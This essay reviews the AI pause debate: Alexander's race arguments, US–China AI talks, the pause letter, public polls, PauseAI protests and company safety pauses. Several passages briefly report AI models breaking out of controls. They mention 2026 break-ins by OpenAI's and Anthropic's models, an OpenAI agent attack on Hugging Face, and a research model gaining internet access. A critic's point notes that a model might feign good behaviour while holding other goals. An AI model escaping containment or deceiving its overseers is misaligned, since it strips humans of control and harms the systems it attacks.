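In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Alexander argued that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country ended up with them. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a slightly worse one.

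He allowed two exceptions. The first was that if somebody worked out how to align AI, it would be good for them to build it before less careful people did, but he called this "academic" because nobody knew how. The second was a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a few months' lead becomes overwhelming. He doubted this would happen, and everyone he knew who expected it also expected the AI to escape human control. He complained that people were inconsistent, dismissing alignment because they saw AI as just another technology while insisting that America must not lose the race.

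A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that these had all been races. America's lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, through two world wars. The commenter added that a large lead gives a country room for safety, as it had with American nuclear power. Others answered that Germany's real problems in the Second World War were a smaller industrial base and a shortage of oil. The commenter was right that a technological lead can matter for decades without being permanent, but a seven-month lead is a much weaker reason to hurry.

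Alexander addressed China directly in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. This time he accepted the race for the sake of argument and asked how much safety rules would cost. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one or two years. The rules he considered required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests would cost OpenAI $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train its next major model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost to about 1%, and he allowed another 1% for future rules, which would reduce America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times.

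If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a 2% cost sets America back by only three to six days, and a 10% cost by two to four weeks. Alexander cited estimates that selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American advantage to about twofold, which by the same reckoning would erase most of the lead. He noted that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported those sales.

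Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that compliance slows an organisation by more than it costs. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he thought the strain on the business was far greater than 2.5%. He also doubted Alexander's claim that China was content to follow closely and concentrate on applications because its leaders didn't believe in superintelligence. DeepSeek's chief executive does believe in it, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly if it changes its mind. He added that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

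Krishnan didn't estimate the strain at Facebook, and he conceded that most current proposals didn't yet seem to have such an effect. But he found the weakest part of Alexander's calculation, the 1% figure, which came from a few conversations. Safety rules would have to be many times more burdensome than Alexander thought before they used up a year's lead.

Alexander was defending modest rules, and his argument doesn't extend to a pause, because a country that pauses alone for six months falls six months behind where it would have been. He noted that PauseAI, a campaign group, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty. He also granted that competition with China might become a fair objection if stronger rules ever slowed American AI substantially. So in 2025 he still accepted the race argument against a large slowdown by America alone.

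### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A treaty would avoid the problem, but Alexander wrote in 2022 that getting one with China sounded "really hard". After a summit in September 2026, the United States did at least announce a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

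Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

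None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either check what the other is building. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. In Grace's game, if both see the danger as in the middle range, each wants to hold back if the other will, so talks that build trust could be enough. If both think disaster is unlikely, each would gain by cheating, and an agreement would need inspections or something like the chip-tracking Alexander mentioned in 2025.

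Grace was more hopeful than Alexander about mutual restraint among countries. She pointed out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, despite having no explicit agreement not to, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. She also thought that if fear of China was all that stopped America from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

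Alexander thought a treaty that stopped only AI development would be unfair to America. America is mostly building AI, while China is still learning to make the chips, so China could use the time to catch up. In his view, a fair treaty would have to restrict Chinese chipmaking too, compensate America in some other way, or wait five to ten years until both countries were at the same stage.

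## Did the pause letter and PauseAI bring the losses the essay warned of?

Alexander warned in 2022 that if the AI safety community turned on the AI companies, it could lose their safety teams and access to their models, the goodwill of AI researchers, and help with interim measures. Grace denied that asking for caution meant turning on anyone. She argued that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world and many agree that AI is a serious danger, so a push for caution serves them too. She also didn't think they had a moral right to endanger everybody else. She worried that talk of "defection" could do damage, just as someone who calls every evening with friends "cheating on my partner" may eventually upset the partner.

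If Grace was right that retaliation would be a punishment and not proof of betrayal, Alexander's list is a set of predictions about who would retaliate and how. Nobody could check them in August 2022, when hardly anyone was campaigning for a slowdown, but that changed within eight months.

### Six months, starting now

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety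 rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Soares and three people at DeepMind also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

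OpenAI had recently written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. The institute quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now."

No company paused. Altman said in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported. He also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI could therefore have promised much of what the letter asked with little change to its plans, but it didn't.

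Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he hadn't expected the companies to stop, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said he had seen "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

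It's hard to know how much the letter contributed to the new openness. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett recalled that people worried about AI had almost never demanded strict, immediate regulation before 2022, and that such demands had since become commonplace. He thought this was mainly because AI had become more capable and the public was paying more attention. If he was right, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were a large part of why people began to speak openly, and the institute's audience was already receptive.

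### What the public told pollsters

On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". It found that 69% were in favour (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% were against and 18% didn't know.

The question opened with a statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have swayed some respondents. YouGov checked this later in the month by splitting a new sample into three groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the case for a pause, and 60% with both sides. The introduction made little difference in that test, although no version reached 69%.

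Other polls found somewhat less support. In a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, listed by AI Impacts, 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it after reading arguments for and against. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research and 25% opposed it.

These results count against Byrnes's expectation that a slowdown would fail because voters like technological progress. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and none of these polls shows that people would change their vote over AI, or would still favour a pause once they had to give something up for it.

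### From Brussels to Downing Street

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to its *About Us* page, the group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can prove the systems are safe and keep them under democratic control. It also wants an international AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. It protested at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, and outside OpenAI's headquarters three months later. It says it has built a presence in more than 15 countries, with thousands of supporters and volunteers, on about $600,000.

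PauseAI's protests drew tiny crowds for a long time. According to Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explained in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Grace about Alexander's essay, found one PauseAI protest so small and brief that he decided to do something harder to ignore, and went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London offices for a week.

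In 2026 other movements joined in. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, on 20 October, had partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes one of that day's rallies. On 21 November about a thousand people, most of them young, marched from near the BBC to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, says PauseAI drew them. Two weeks later the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped bring hundreds more, behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Zuckerberg.

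Alexander suggested in 2022 that people in AI safety might form a coalition with organised labour and others who had their own reasons to dislike AI. Something like that coalition now exists, although a thousand marchers is a small number for a movement with majority support in some polls.

### Alexander compares OpenAI to ExxonMobil

Alexander had lost patience with OpenAI about three weeks before the pause letter. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he discussed the same company statement that the institute would later quote. He imagined ExxonMobil eloquently promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. He had joked in 2022 about environmentalists who went to oil companies' parties, and he now wondered whether the companies were "maybe just lying".

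Alexander did try to construct a good argument for OpenAI's speed. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead and can use up that lead by slowing down whenever they like. They should wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers will learn more from advanced systems than from early chatbots. He wasn't convinced, because the leads kept disappearing. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and he concluded that the research had "just moved everyone forward together and burned timelines for no reason". He also doubted that companies racing now would behave responsibly later, when the stakes were higher.

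His advice was much milder than his diagnosis. He proposed thanking OpenAI, holding it to its promises and helping to make them more precise, while adding that nobody had to "stop preparing for them to betray us". In the 2022 essay, the safety community was the side that might betray the other. When Akash shared the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023), commenter Geoffrey Miller went further than Alexander. He thought effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies as the real danger.

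By October Alexander was considering a pause himself. In *Pause For Thought* (2023) he surveyed a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Many had signed the institute's letter, but the organisers couldn't find one who would defend a six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. A pause might also create a compute overhang, the danger Altman had given as a reason to hurry.

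Participants preferred other kinds of pause. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous and last no longer than the leaders' advantage over their rivals. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had an agency to vet new models, as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Some wanted a total stop. Alexander was willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause, in a strong form if other countries joined and a weaker one if they didn't. He was wary of giving up AI for good. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, catastrophe or severe decline within a century was more likely than not.

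Elmore told him by email that he had taken too much of this classification from her opponents. Campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause, and she wished he would consider that nobody might ever solve alignment.

### Could campaigning make things worse?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that campaigners were unlikely to get a global pause that did what they wanted. If they did, she thought the world government needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

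Belrose argued that under a partial pause, the least cautious researchers would move to countries outside it or work for them remotely. Companies inside it would look for loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. Safety researchers might need government permission for their experiments and would have only older models to study. Belrose considered access to new models very important because she thought the theorists who worked before such models existed had led the field into dead ends.

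Alexander found the fear of tyranny silly. He argued that when global treaties fail, it's usually because countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work. He also said that governments could negotiate a pause and sign only if enough others agreed, which would reduce the harm from countries that stay out. The few alignment researchers he had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. None of this addresses Belrose's point about loopholes, which would remain even in a treaty that everyone signed.

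Her argument also rested on optimism about alignment, which she thought was going well because companies had succeeded in making chatbots behave. Critics such as Byrnes replied that a model might behave well towards people with power over it while having other goals. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models make her optimism harder to share, though a pause might not have prevented them.

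Ben Landau-Taylor attacked the campaigners' record in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in Palladium magazine. He argued that people afraid of AI had inspired the founding of OpenAI and other companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. He said they were now taking the same message to Western governments, which might respond as the companies' founders had.

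This is a serious charge against the community's earlier strategy, and Alexander made a version of it himself when he complained that safety people kept creating AI companies. It's less persuasive against PauseAI. Those companies' founders had concluded that careful people should build AI first, whereas PauseAI's message is that nobody should build it yet. By 2023 the companies' products were also demonstrating AI's power far more effectively than any protester could. A government might still take from the campaign only the idea that AI is powerful, and campaigners can't control that.

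Elmore thought the greater mistake was leaving the public out. Effective altruists were practiced at dealing with companies and regulators but distrusted protests and advertising. She argued that a democracy was a good place to campaign against AI, since people in most Western countries already disliked it, and she led protests at Meta's San Francisco office. The polls support her view of what the public would accept, but the turnout suggests that she underestimated how hard it would be to get people to protest.

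### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI's actions in the months after the pause letter did not look like punishment of safety researchers. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. In July OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

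OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Alexander feared losses like this, but the cause he had in mind doesn't fit well. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing commercial pressure, which had grown enormously since ChatGPT, and didn't mention campaigners.

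A fight inside OpenAI may also have mattered. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's support, and reinstated him within days. Shortly before the dismissal, according to the New York Times, Altman had reproached a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety. This is better evidence for Alexander's worry than anything involving PauseAI, which had no power over the company, because it suggests that Altman minded criticism from someone who did.

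Outsiders' access to models seems to have improved. In March 2023 Alexander guessed that OpenAI's talk of independent audits referred to ARC Evals, a new project for testing models. That project became METR, which in 2026 investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reasoned during their attack on Hugging Face. The British government set up an institute that tests companies' models, and Transformer credits the institute with inspiring similar bodies elsewhere.

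This is a fairly weak test of Alexander's prediction, because the AI safety community as a whole never turned against the AI companies. Many of its members kept working at them while a small, separate group protested outside. Managers could easily tell the two groups apart, and might have reacted differently if their own safety staff had joined the protests.

### Luddites, recruits and a $100 million fund

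Alexander and Byrnes both expected AI researchers to see campaigners as enemies. The pause letter didn't obviously have that effect, since many of its signatories were AI researchers, including Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. More than 100 professors of AI then signed the statement about extinction. The British institute also recruited leading technical staff from the companies, which would have been difficult if safety work had come to seem disloyal.

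But signatures come from people who already agree. To measure lost goodwill, somebody would have to survey students and engineers who didn't sign, both before and after the campaigns began. Polls of the general public can't replace those surveys.

The protests have put the community's reputation at some risk. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group separate from PauseAI, and both groups condemned violence. Two months earlier, the writer Anton Leicht had argued that a popular movement would risk linking reasonable safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". But radicals can also help moderates, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer. She gave the example of Insulate Britain. Its road blockades were unpopular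 but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

The companies' behaviour looks most like Alexander's warning when it comes to helping with regulation. Safety advocates working inside government had successes after the letter, including President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among its backers.

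Campaigners may have contributed to this, but companies have reason to fight rules that would cost them money, whoever proposes them. The fund also had well over a hundred times as much money as PauseAI says it has had in its whole existence, which would be far out of proportion if the motive was fear of protesters. The fund was more likely aimed at the ordinary regulation that insiders had been quietly winning, and they couldn't have protected that by not calling for a slowdown.

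### The companies' own pauses

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

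This pause was much shorter than the six months the institute had wanted, and it involved one company responding to its own failure. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. There's no evidence that campaigners caused either pause, and the national walkout came nearly three weeks after the longer-planned work had resumed.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to what Alexander had hoped the companies would do together. They wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A year earlier, Brockman had helped pay for a campaign against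 AI regulation.

Years of protests hadn't prevented such an offer. It's unclear whether they helped bring it about, because OpenAI had raised the idea of agreed limits before the pause letter came out.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published the company's figures for perplexity, the measure OpenAI had suggested, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But Kaplan thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A company might then stay within the limit while its models kept getting more powerful. Belrose had similarly predicted that companies would exploit a poor definition of a frontier model.
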